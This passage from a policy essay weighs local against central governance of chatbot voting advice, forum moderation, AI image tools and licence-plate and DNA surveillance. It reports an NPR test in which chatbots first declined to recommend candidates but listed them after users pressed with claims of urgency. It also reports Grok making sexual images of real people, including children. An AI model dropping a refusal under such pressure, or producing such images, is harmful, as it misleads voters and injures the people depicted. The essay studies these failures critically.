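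General chatbots do worse on consistency. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to them. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, while a simple formula that used experts' ratings of the parties picked it for about 19%. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula.

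Atkinson and Saproza can't say why. The AfD may appear more often in the training data, or Gemini may rate the centre-right CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. When Dormuth and colleagues asked three other models for their own opinions, the answers agreed most with the Greens and the left and least with the AfD, so nobody can correct for the bias by assuming it always favours the same side. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with established voting tools. In *AP warns* (2025), it reported that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

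The Dutch authority called on chatbot providers to prevent their systems from being used for voting advice. Judging by Atkinson and Saproza's evidence, this goes too far. Gemini's choice matched voters' views better than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, and worse in about 12%. The gain was 43% larger for the people least interested in politics, whom questionnaires like the Wahl-O-Mat tend to miss, than for the most interested. Three issues are a weak basis for choosing a party, and voters may have had other good reasons for their choice, but a ban would take away some real help.

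Refusals can also fail when users keep prompting. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates before the US midterms. In NPR's test, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some claiming that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter. The test covered only three imaginary voters in New York, so it doesn't show how often refusals fail.

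Peter and Devlin's own design needs the same scrutiny. They expect a central chatbot to stay accurate through retrieval, in which a program finds passages in trusted documents and the model answers from them. Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE already used retrieval from the parties' manifestos. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a government chatbot could still get a quarter of party positions wrong. The central designer also has power. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss tool Smartvote showing that seemingly small choices about questions, weights and the measure of similarity substantially changed the recommendations.

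So the authority's best-proven contribution is the set of party answers with a published formula, and the lightest adequate remedy builds on that. Anyone who offers voters a supposedly neutral guide should have to take party positions from the parties' own answers, publish how it matches voters to parties, and let an independent tester check it before voting starts. A language model could hold the conversation while ordinary software does the matching, which would keep much of the benefit for people who would never fill in a questionnaire. Churches, newspapers and community groups could build their own guides that meet these requirements. The test therefore supports Peter and Devlin's view that the facts need central oversight, but it doesn't require a single central chatbot.

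The answer changes again if the party's chatbot openly speaks for the party and describes only the party's own programme. Voters can discount what it tells them, as they do with a leaflet, and rival parties can offer their own chatbots. The test then ends at question 3, and the party keeps control. Peter and Devlin would probably still object, because supporters might talk to nothing else. They might, but leaflets and party newspapers carry the same risk, and only evidence that chatbots are much worse would justify stopping a party from explaining itself. If the chatbot began to invent positions for its rivals, the floor would apply to the party again.

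### How people misuse the test

The easiest way to misuse the criteria is to call every disagreement a spillover. Suppose a religious group on the mainland wants the island's characters to stop praying to a sea god. It may call the prayers harmful to the public, but it can't name anyone the characters have lied about, exposed or put at risk. Its complaint would also be just as strong if no outsider ever played the game, which is another sign of a disagreement rather than a spillover. The number of complaints is poor evidence of a spillover, because a campaign can generate thousands from people who have never heard the dialogue. The challenger should have to identify a specific output and a person it affected.

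A community can cheat in the opposite direction by defining itself so broadly that nobody is outside it. The association might announce that it represents "all coastal peoples", which would make the insulted mainlanders members and cut the outside share from 95% to zero, even though the characters still made the same remarks. A company does something similar when it describes its community as everyone who uses its products. In such cases, the supposed members can't point to a meeting they could have attended or a vote they could have cast, and the broad definition often first appears after someone complains. Challengers can do the reverse by counting only the five people on the association's committee as the community. The solution in both cases is to count the people who had a say in this decision, whatever the group calls itself.

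The third misuse, comparing a real community with an ideal centre, is harder to spot because the person doing it is often sincere. They give figures for the community's errors but only describe what the centre would do, without a budget, staff or a starting date. Voting advice in Europe is an example. The AI Act's *Recital 62* says that systems intended to influence how people vote should count as high-risk, but the rules for such systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* also warns that the word "intended" makes it very difficult to bring any AI application under these rules. A general chatbot that recommends parties only when users press it could easily fall outside them. Anyone who proposes to move voting advice to Brussels today should have to compare the local guides with the rules as they stand.

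Defenders of local control can make the same mistake. Peter and Devlin's community-owned characters are also imaginary, and a studio's real characters, with all their stereotypes, will look bad in comparison. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that someone still has to test whether communities would find the results acceptable and whether a LoRA can overcome the biases of the underlying model.

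## Content moderation: when a community's speech rules affect people elsewhere

Most of an online forum's rules concern its own conversation. A forum for bereaved parents may delete jokes that a comedy forum would welcome, and a chess forum may delete every post about politics. Reddit, which has many thousands of forums called subreddits, leaves such choices to volunteer moderators. The company writes guidelines for all subreddits and punishes those that break them, while each subreddit's moderators add their own rules and remove posts that don't fit (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022, *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*). An AI moderator can remove posts under a written policy while the volunteers continue to write that policy.

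If the chess forum deletes someone's post, they can put it somewhere else. Rules about tone, topic and relevance therefore rarely get past the first of the six questions, so the forum decides them. Norms vary so much between subreddits that *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) judged behaviour antisocial only by the standards of the subreddit where it took place. The exception is a forum with no substitute, such as the only page that carries a valley's flood warnings. If its moderators exclude people from the next town, those people can't get the warnings elsewhere.

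Other effects reach people outside the forum. Members may take their hostility to places where people never asked for it, or they may post lies about someone, or sexual pictures of them, without that person ever seeing the posts. People can often block hostile speech that reaches them, but usually not speech that describes or depicts them.

### Raids on other forums

In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) looked for raids in Reddit data from January 2014 to April 2017. They started with 137,113 posts in which a member of one subreddit linked to a discussion in another. For each, they checked whether the first subreddit's members then commented more in the linked discussion than in a similar discussion that had not been linked. This happened in 22,075 cases, and in 1,809 of those the linking post was hostile. One such post invited r/conspiracy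 to look at the "brainwashed idiots" in r/Documentaries.

The raids did measurable damage. In the raided discussions, 20.5% of comments were deleted, compared with 0.8% in similar ones. Over the following month, the defenders posted less in their own subreddit, while the attackers posted more there. Friendly or neutral links had no such effects, so most traffic between communities was harmless.

Fewer than 1% of the subreddits that posted links started 74% of the raids. This is a good argument against a strict uniform rule, which would burden thousands of communities because of a few. The figure has weaknesses, though, because the software that identified hostile posts was right about 80% of the time, and large subreddits start more conflicts partly because they have more members. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit*, which used a different measure of conflict, found that 77.2%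 of conflicts ran in both directions. A platform therefore needs to check the history between two forums before it decides which one is the outsider.

A forum's AI moderator would probably miss a call for a raid, because the post may break none of the forum's rules. The platform could fix this by adding one sentence to every forum's policy to forbid calls to harass people elsewhere. This would restrict few people. Kumar and colleagues found that very active members start the raids, though less active ones carry them out. The platform could also warn the target. Given one link that sent a surge of visitors and one that didn't, Kumar and colleagues' best model would identify the one that did about 76% of the time. That is accurate enough to alert a moderator but not to punish anyone.

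The target forum can sometimes defend itself too. Defenders who argued directly with the attackers were more likely to stay active afterwards than those who talked among themselves. But confident communities may be more willing to argue and harder to drive out, so arguing back may not be what kept their members active. Even if it does help, a support group for abuse victims shouldn't have to argue with its attackers.

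### What happens after a ban

Reddit banned five subreddits for harassment in 2015. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two of them in 2017 and found that the members who remained on Reddit cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) adds that Reddit soon neutralised the banned members' attempts to regroup. The bans therefore worked on Reddit, but data from Reddit don't cover what people did after they left.

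Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two later groups that moved from Reddit to their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in November 2017. They compared more than six million posts from the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after it. They used a Google program to score how toxic each post was, meaning how rude and likely to drive others away.

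| Change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
| Daily posts per active member | +31% | +123% |
| Toxic share of posts that mention a favourite target, such as "leftists" | +42% | No significant change |

The average in the second row rose because the most active members were the most likely to move, not because the bans led a committed core to post more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames across the old and new sites and found that a typical member who moved posted about 43% less than before in the Trump group and 31% less in the other group.

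For the Trump group, the harm shrank overall but became more concentrated. If posts about its favourite targets fell as much as other posts, to 45% of their old number, and the toxic share rose to 1.42 times its old level, then toxic posts about those targets fell by about 36%. That is an improvement for the people they insult, but it may not be one if the main danger is that members encourage one another to harass or attack someone, because newcomers to the site now met a more hostile group with no Reddit staff watching. The toxic share fell in the months after the move, though Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that it may have settled above its old level.

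Some of the hostility also returned to Reddit. Russo and colleagues studied the same two groups and r/GenderCritical, a forum for radical feminists opposed to transgender rights. They compared 1,478 people who posted both on Reddit and on a group's new site with an equal number of similar former members who posted only on Reddit, over 18 weeks before and after each ban. Both sets of users became more toxic on Reddit, but the increase was larger among those who used both sites, by 23% for r/The_Donald, 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels.

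The comparison controls for lasting differences between people, such as their politics. It can't rule out that the ban made some members angrier than others, and that the angriest both joined the new site and behaved worse on Reddit. The effect grew with how much people posted on the new site, which fits either explanation. The group active on both sites was also small. For r/The_Donald, Russo and colleagues found about 1,000 such people and almost 11,000 active on Reddit alone.

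None of these studies measured harm to people who use neither site. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz came closer in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), a study of attacks on refugees in Germany. When hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks increased more in towns with many Facebook users than in otherwise similar towns with few. The link weakened during internet and Facebook outages, which local attitudes alone can't easily explain. Refugees could be attacked whether or not they used Facebook themselves. But the study measured exposure to Facebook as a whole, so it doesn't trace any particular attack to a post or a forum's rule.

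All this evidence predates capable AI agents. A raid in 2016 needed dozens of people willing to type insults, but one person with a few agents could now produce as many comments. The finding that a handful of communities cause most of the trouble may still hold, but a community's size is probably a worse guide than it was to how much trouble it can cause.

A platform that considers only its own pages will ban communities too readily, since it doesn't count the harm they do on the sites they move to. Reddit has a milder option, quarantine, which removes a subreddit from search results and the front page and shows visitors a warning before they enter. The members stay on Reddit, where the company can see them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that platforms act sooner, before a community is big enough to move together. That would probably reduce the damage elsewhere, but it also means acting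 on less evidence, and many rude new forums would never have become dangerous. A review date and a chance to reform would make early quarantine easier to justify than an early ban.

### How fediverse servers cut each other off

On the fediverse, independently run servers exchange messages, and no company can ban a community from the whole network. An administrator who rejects another server's rules can *defederate* from it, which stops messages between the two servers. Both keep running and can still exchange messages with the other servers.

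*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) compared accounts on both sides of a block between servers with similar accounts that no block had affected. Activity fell among the affected accounts on the blocked servers, but not among those on the blocking servers. The study found no evidence that messages became more or less toxic on either side.

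This is encouraging for local authority. A server can block hostile messages with little harm to its own members and without a network-wide rule. Blocking does harm the blocked server, including members who did nothing wrong, though they can usually move to another one. It also doesn't seem to improve anyone's behavior, so it protects people only from messages that would otherwise have reached them.

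Suppose members of one server trade AI-generated sexual pictures of a local teacher. Fifty other servers defederate from it, so their members no longer see the pictures. But the teacher, who has no account on the fediverse, is no better off. The block may even hurt the teacher, because a friend on one of the fifty servers might otherwise have seen the pictures and told the teacher about them. The teacher needs help from someone with power over the server itself, such as the company that hosts it or a court.

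### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could give Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users spread on X at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that Grok had made. Women were also targets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

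In the Reddit cases, the platform was the higher authority that could restrain a forum, but here the platform's own tool caused the harm. X and xAI, which develops Grok, decided what the chatbot would do, and their decisions could affect anyone whose photograph a user could find, including people who had never used X.

All of the six questions except the fifth are easy to answer here. The injury is grave, the victims can't avoid it, and it is permanent once others have saved copies, so a check on the tool should have come before its release. According to Vergnolle's account of internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

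It is less certain that a higher authority would do better, because regulators have been slow. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. That is the right way to investigate when victims may not know they are victims. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). After nine months, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. X's measures may not have been enough, since IBTimes UK's *Grok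 Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material was still on the Grok platform.

One problem is that the laws apply to particular services, while the injury is the same whichever service produces it. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Online Safety Act covers a system if its users can interact with one another, if it works as a search engine or if it produces pornography, and many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. Ofcom concluded that it could pursue X, which spread the images, but not xAI. The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess their own risks. X filed three yearly reports without mentioning Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok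 because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. A company that chooses which of its services to assess can leave out the dangerous ones, much as a community can avoid counting harm to outsiders by calling everyone a member.

A minimum standard for what the tool will refuse to make fits this problem. An image generator that refuses to sexualise photographs of real people can still restore old family pictures or show a friend on the moon, so its users lose little. Refusal also stops the image before anyone can copy it, whereas a removal rule takes effect only after someone has posted it. The standard is easier to enforce against X and xAI than against people who run deepfake models at home, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change the chatbot for everyone at once.

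Europe has now adopted such a rule, a ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are a better answer than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. Enforcement is the harder part, but a company can't escape the ban, as it could the older law, by leaving a chatbot out of a risk report. Britain has adopted a rule about the spread of such images. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The two rules work best together, since some images will come from tools that no regulator can reach.

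### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan is an American message board with a reputation for tolerating almost anything. It has more than 20 million visitors a month, about 1.4 million of them in Britain, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*. In 2025 Ofcom asked it for a record of how it had assessed the risk of illegal content, got no answer and fined it £20,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, made up of £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment and £20,000 for terms of service that didn't explain how the site protects people from criminal content, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026).

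4chan refused to pay. It and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that the British law violates Americans' right to free speech, as Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025) reports. The court dismissed the suit, but the judge remarked that American courts generally won't enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and needn't always enforce foreign penalties even when they are constitutional. 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), quotes the opinion in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. The judge's remarks aren't binding, because the decision didn't depend on them, but they are a fair guide to what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom renewed its demand in July, Byrne replied with an AI-generated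 picture of a hamster.

Spillovers run in both directions here. 4chan's rules let British children see pornography, and few people think a ten-year-old's choice to visit the site makes that acceptable. Britain's rule, in turn, imposes costs on an American site whose operators have no vote in Britain. Ofcom responds that the Act protects people in the UK and doesn't limit what anyone else may see. It compares 4chan to a foreign company that sells unsafe toys to British children. This is much the same argument as California's on pork, and it is strong when applied to age checks for British visitors. Nearly 80% of the hundred most popular pornography sites in Britain now have age checks.

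The toy comparison works less well for the paperwork, because a toymaker chooses to ship to Britain, while a website is open to every country unless it blocks some. One risk assessment for one regulator is a modest burden. If 100 countries each required their own, a small forum could spend more time on assessments than on moderation, even if each requirement were reasonable. A site can avoid Britain's requirement by blocking visitors from Britain. It would lose some readers, but people elsewhere could still use it.

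*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of testimony that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave to a parliamentary committee on 20 October. Companies had paid two of eleven fines under the Online Safety Act. Of the sites that hadn't paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were running as before. Dawes accepted that Ofcom might never recover some of the money if foreign courts blocked enforcement. Fines are evidently a poor remedy against a site with no staff, offices or money in the country that issues them.

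Blocking fits better, because each country would then apply its own rule at home. Ofcom can ask a British court to make internet providers cut off a site, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it, but the court must find the order proportionate. Byrne, who otherwise concedes almost nothing to Ofcom, accepts that Britain has the sovereign right to block 4chan. But a block would cut 1.4 million visitors off from the whole site, including its lawful discussions, to keep children from part of it. Anyone determined could get around it with a VPN, which makes a visitor appear to be in another country. VPNs weaken the case for a block but don't destroy it, since a child who comes across pornography by accident isn't using a VPN to reach it.

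A block would not protect a British woman whose picture someone has altered and posted on 4chan, though, because Americans could still see it, and so could her colleagues on a business trip. She needs a rule that binds the site where it is based. The United States has such a rule in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires sites like 4chan to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. Countries can agree on a shared minimum like this more easily than on a shared rule about pornography, because even if they disagree about what adults may look at, they can still agree that nobody should appear in pornography against their will.

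Congress is also considering bills, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, that would remove foreign regulators' legal immunity, so that Americans who receive their orders could sue them in federal court. When an American court refuses to collect a British fine, Britain can still block the site. Making Ofcom pay damages for orders about British visitors would go further, because America's speech rules would then govern what Britain may do for people in Britain. Byrne sees these bills as protection against censorship from abroad, and says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms. That would be a good reason to limit what Ofcom can demand concerning the sites' visitors outside Britain, but not to punish it for protecting the British public.

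Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), last updated in April, lists the case as open. By late October, 4chan had neither paid nor complied, and Byrne thought Ofcom might seek a block next.

### The censorship objection

Byrne calls all of this censorship, and the complaint applies to any test based on harm to outsiders. People usually speak to affect someone, so much valuable speech has effects outside the group where it starts. A government that wants to close a dissidents' forum can say that the forum endangers public order. It could even cite Müller and Schwarz to justify banning an opposition party's posts about immigration. AI moderators make this problem worse because they can enforce a vague rule on every post, while human censors could enforce it only occasionally.

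Rules with a better motive can also silence people. In a July 2026 Techdirt article on Britain's plan to ban under-16s from social media, Paige Collings and Jillian York object that adults will also have to prove their age, and that no reliable method protects everyone's privacy. Young people would lose educational videos and contact with distant relatives. Age checks on pornography restrict much less, but they raise the same privacy problem, and people who don't want to hand over an identity document may stop reading lawful material.

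The best reply distinguishes speech by how it causes harm. Mill thought that anyone should be free to write in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. Newspaper readers have time to think and to hear an answer. Likewise, a community's speech should not count as an injury when it harms outsiders only by persuading people who remain free to disagree. This protects the dissidents and the opposition party, however much damage their opponents expect from their opinions. Grok's images would still count as an injury because they hurt the people in them whether or not they persuade anyone. So would a post that gives a stranger's address and tells members to go there tonight.

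Harm to a person justifies overriding a community's speech rules only if the harm is also a wrong that the law can describe without judging the speaker's opinion, such as a damaging falsehood, a threat or a sexual image made without consent. A local news forum that proves the mayor took bribes seriously harms the mayor, but it should be free to publish that proof. Some cases will still be close. For example, a leaked letter may expose both a politician's corruption and a child's illness, and the forum could publish the first and black out the second.

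Who decides matters as much as the definition. Deleting too much is worse when a national regulator does it than when a forum does, because the regulator can silence people across the whole country. The local rule should therefore stand in doubtful cases about opinion. Anyone who wants to override it should have to persuade a court independent of the government, and the court's order should apply to the offending post before it applies to the whole forum.

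This leaves some harm without a remedy in speech law. If Müller and Schwarz are right, a steady flow of lawful hostility can contribute to violence even though no single post incites it. Governments can still guard refugee housing and prosecute attackers, and platforms can stop recommending the material to people who didn't look for it. Those measures will probably prevent less violence than a ban on hostile opinions would, at least if an honest government ran the ban, but whoever won the next election would inherit the power to ban opinions.

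## Surveillance: when one community's choice to watch exposes others

A town's surveillance camera records everyone who passes it. Residents can question the council about the camera or vote for people who will take it down, but commuters, delivery drivers and visiting relatives usually can't. Even if every resident consents to the camera, they can't consent on behalf of these outsiders. Databases of faces or DNA raise the same problem, because the people who build them can learn about others who never agreed to take part.

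### How a town's cameras join a national network

An automatic number-plate reader photographs passing cars and turns each plate into text, stored with the time and place. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, is the leading American supplier. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, reports that the company had more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Police can search its records by plate number, or by details such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. They can also list the cars that have visited a particular place, or that often appear near one another.

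Each customer decides who else may search its cameras: nobody, named police forces, forces within its state or within a certain distance, or forces across the country. A force can normally search the nationwide pool only if it shares its own data, according to 404 Media's *Flock removes states from national lookup tool after ICE and abortion searches*. By sharing, a town with a dozen cameras gains access to tens of thousands. This helps the town's police but also makes everyone who drives through the town easier for distant forces to find.

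### Searches for immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people for the federal government, had no contract with Flock in early 2025, but local police searched Flock's license plate data on its behalf. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* describes search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs contained more than 4,000 searches that police around the country ran for federal agencies or that apparently concerned immigration. The searches took place between June 2024 and May 2025, according to *Reason*. Illinois had by then banned the use of plate data for immigration enforcement.

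The count depends partly on the reasons officers typed in. It misses searches that officers ran to help ICE but labelled only "investigation". It may also include some searches that weren't for immigration enforcement, since a few forces that entered "immigration" as the reason denied enforcing immigration law (The Barbed Wire, 2025).

The University of Washington researchers found that the Border Patrol had searched local cameras itself. At least eight forces in Washington state had shared their data with it directly, and its searches also appeared in the logs of ten others that had not explicitly authorised them. Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) says that every customer has complete control over sharing, and that the company never shares data without a customer's knowledge or permission.

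That is hard to reconcile with what the police said. Officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood told reporters that they hadn't known about the searches until the researchers contacted them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Auburn and Lakewood had turned on direct sharing with the Border Patrol. Renton had not, though it may have ticked the single box that opens a force's cameras to national searches; the records are inconclusive. By then, journalists in Colorado had discovered a federal pilot programme, and Flock had admitted that it had "communicated poorly". It later removed federal agencies from national and statewide searches.

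A council can't weigh a risk that its own police don't know about, and some of the agencies that search local cameras are hard to anticipate. 404 Media's *Florida's wildlife cops are searching thousands of Flock cameras for ICE* quotes an observer who doubted that many cities had considered Florida's fish and wildlife officers when they debated buying cameras.

### The search for a woman who had an abortion

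On 9 May 2025 a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the logs and police reports. The first search covered a week of records from 17,684 cameras. The second covered a month of records from 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, some of them in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

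The sheriff said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death, according to 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*. But the lead detective's sworn affidavit describes a "death investigation" of a fetus, more than two weeks after the abortion. Deputies asked prosecutors whether they could charge her and learned that Texas law didn't allow it. Her partner had reported her, and prosecutors later charged him over an assault on her.

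The sergeant wrote a separate account almost a month after the search, when it was already national news, and described worrying that the partner had hurt her. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, cited the case as an example of the system working as it should. The affidavit is better evidence of the investigation's purpose because the detective swore it before the sergeant wrote that account. The sergeant may still have had more than one motive.

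EFF mentions sightings only in Dallas, so the cameras in other states apparently revealed nothing about her. But they could have, and nobody in those states had to approve the search. The 6,809 networks averaged about 12 cameras each. No single town's purchase made a search on this scale possible, and a study of any one town would have found only a tiny contribution to it.

### Which decision spills over

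A vote on "the cameras" usually bundles together four decisions that affect outsiders differently.

| Decision | Effect on a driver from elsewhere | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a camera | A record of passing one place | The town |
| Choosing which cars to look for | A police stop, if the plate is on the list | The town, within state rules |
| Keeping the records | A history that police can search later | The town, up to a state or national limit |
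| Sharing the records | Searches by forces that follow other laws | The state or the nation |

A town can install license plate cameras without keeping much of what they record. New Hampshire law requires police to delete a plate number within three minutes unless it matches a list of wanted cars. Police can still spot a stolen car as it passes a camera, but nobody can use the cameras to reconstruct a month of someone's travel.

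Deleting plate records quickly doesn't help if the problem is the list that plates are checked against. Many police forces let Flock's cameras compare each plate with lists from the FBI's national crime database. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one widely used list targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. So a town that shares no records may still be helping ICE look for people.

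Judges disagree about how the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies to the records. Courts have generally held that drivers on public roads can't expect their movements to be private. But in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that the amendment limits police searches of phone location histories held by technology companies.

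Judge Sara Hill applied that reasoning to number plates on 1 October (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). A Tulsa County deputy had searched for a car largely because it had a California plate, and found about 50 sightings of it in several states over a month. Hill ruled that the deputy needed a warrant and threw out the drugs evidence that followed. The driver had no say in how Tulsa's deputies use the network, or in most of the places that supplied the sightings.

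In November Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) quotes his view that the cameras provide only "a snapshot" of where a car was at one moment. That is a fair description of one camera's record but a poor one of fifty sightings of a car in a month. Lewis also declined to rule on what Flock might become able to do, which is proper caution for a judge, but legislators have to consider those future capabilities.

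Most rulings have favored Lewis's position. *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026) reports that judges dismissed challenges to the cameras in San Jose, California, and in Norfolk, Virginia, where the case is on appeal. Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's decision. For now, drivers can't rely on the Constitution to limit how long towns keep records of them or who searches those records.

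### Audits, state laws and cancelled contracts

Flock gives each customer monthly logs of its own searches and of outsiders' searches of its cameras. The logs are only useful if someone reads them, and Sedro-Woolley told the University of Washington researchers that it had never run the reports, so there were none to release. Five other cities argued that reports they hadn't reviewed weren't public records. The logs also leave out what each search found. The police force that ran the search decides how long to keep its results, so a town can delete its own records after three weeks without affecting copies that a force in another state has already made.

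Illinois' secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit after the Texas search. In August 2025 he announced that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, access to Illinois data. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) reports that this broke a 2023 state law. Capitol Fax's *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025) notes that Giannoulias didn't say the agency had been looking for immigrants. Flock paused its federal pilot programmes and stopped police forces elsewhere from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia. Flock could enforce the law by changing its software, but did so only after officials and journalists found the problem. It also has a commercial reason to keep the network large.

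Newer laws put duties on the supplier as well as the police. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) requires sharing with unauthorised agencies to be off by default and forbids suppliers from changing the settings without the local agency's knowledge or consent. It bans keeping most records for more than 21 days, and it bans searches for immigration enforcement or legally protected health care. Only other Washington agencies may have direct access. Agencies must audit themselves every year, and anyone injured by a violation can sue. The right to sue isn't limited to residents, so it appears to protect a driver from Oregon too.

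Connecticut has a more flexible rule, which took effect in October 2026. Under this rule, described in Chen (2026), *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*, police may share records with forces in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island if those forces promise in writing not to use them for immigration enforcement or to investigate care that is legal in Connecticut. Forces elsewhere, including federal ones, need a judge's warrant, except to check a possible match on a terrorist watchlist. If the state's police standards council finds that an outside force has broken the rules, every Connecticut force must stop sharing with it. The rule preserves most legitimate help between neighbours, and the threat of losing access makes their promises more credible. But it works only if Connecticut detects breaches, which a dishonest officer can hide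 by entering a vague reason for a search.

Many states have no such protection. According to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026), the National Conference of State Legislatures counts at least 28 states with a law on plate readers and lists none in Texas or Oklahoma. In August 2026, however, Texas Governor Greg Abbott banned state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, according to Alajaji and Schwartz's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026).

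Cities and counties are also dropping Flock. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a count of 214 that have done so since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. The count comes from Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance. *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (Green, 2026) reports that the council voted 8–0 that month to stop using the readers. Flock says that new city partnerships have outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one this year. With 165 cancellations by late August, that ratio would imply roughly 1,650 new partnerships, but the company hasn't published a figure.

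Canceling a camera contract protects visitors as well as residents, but only on that town's roads. Residents still pass the next town's cameras on the way to work. Removing the cameras can also take time. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) describes how Plymouth ended its contract after the cameras wrongly flagged Feder's car. A month later the equipment was still up, though the police chief had unplugged it.

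### What relatives' DNA reveals

Genetic surveillance is harder to avoid than surveillance on roads because it can reach people through their relatives. In 2018 California police identified the Golden State Killer, who had murdered at least 13 people, by uploading crime-scene DNA to GEDmatch, a website where people look for relatives. They found distant cousins, built family trees from public records and narrowed the search to Joseph DeAngelo, who had never given the site his DNA.

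Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, worked out how many other people the method could reach. They used 1.28 million DNA profiles from the testing company MyHeritage, where Erlich was chief science officer. About 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative, and 15% a second cousin or closer. (Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents.)

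A third cousin is only a start, because the person could be any of about 850 relatives. Simple facts narrow the list quickly:

1. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles excludes 57% of them, which leaves about 366.
2. Knowing their age to within five years excludes 91% of the rest, which leaves about 33.
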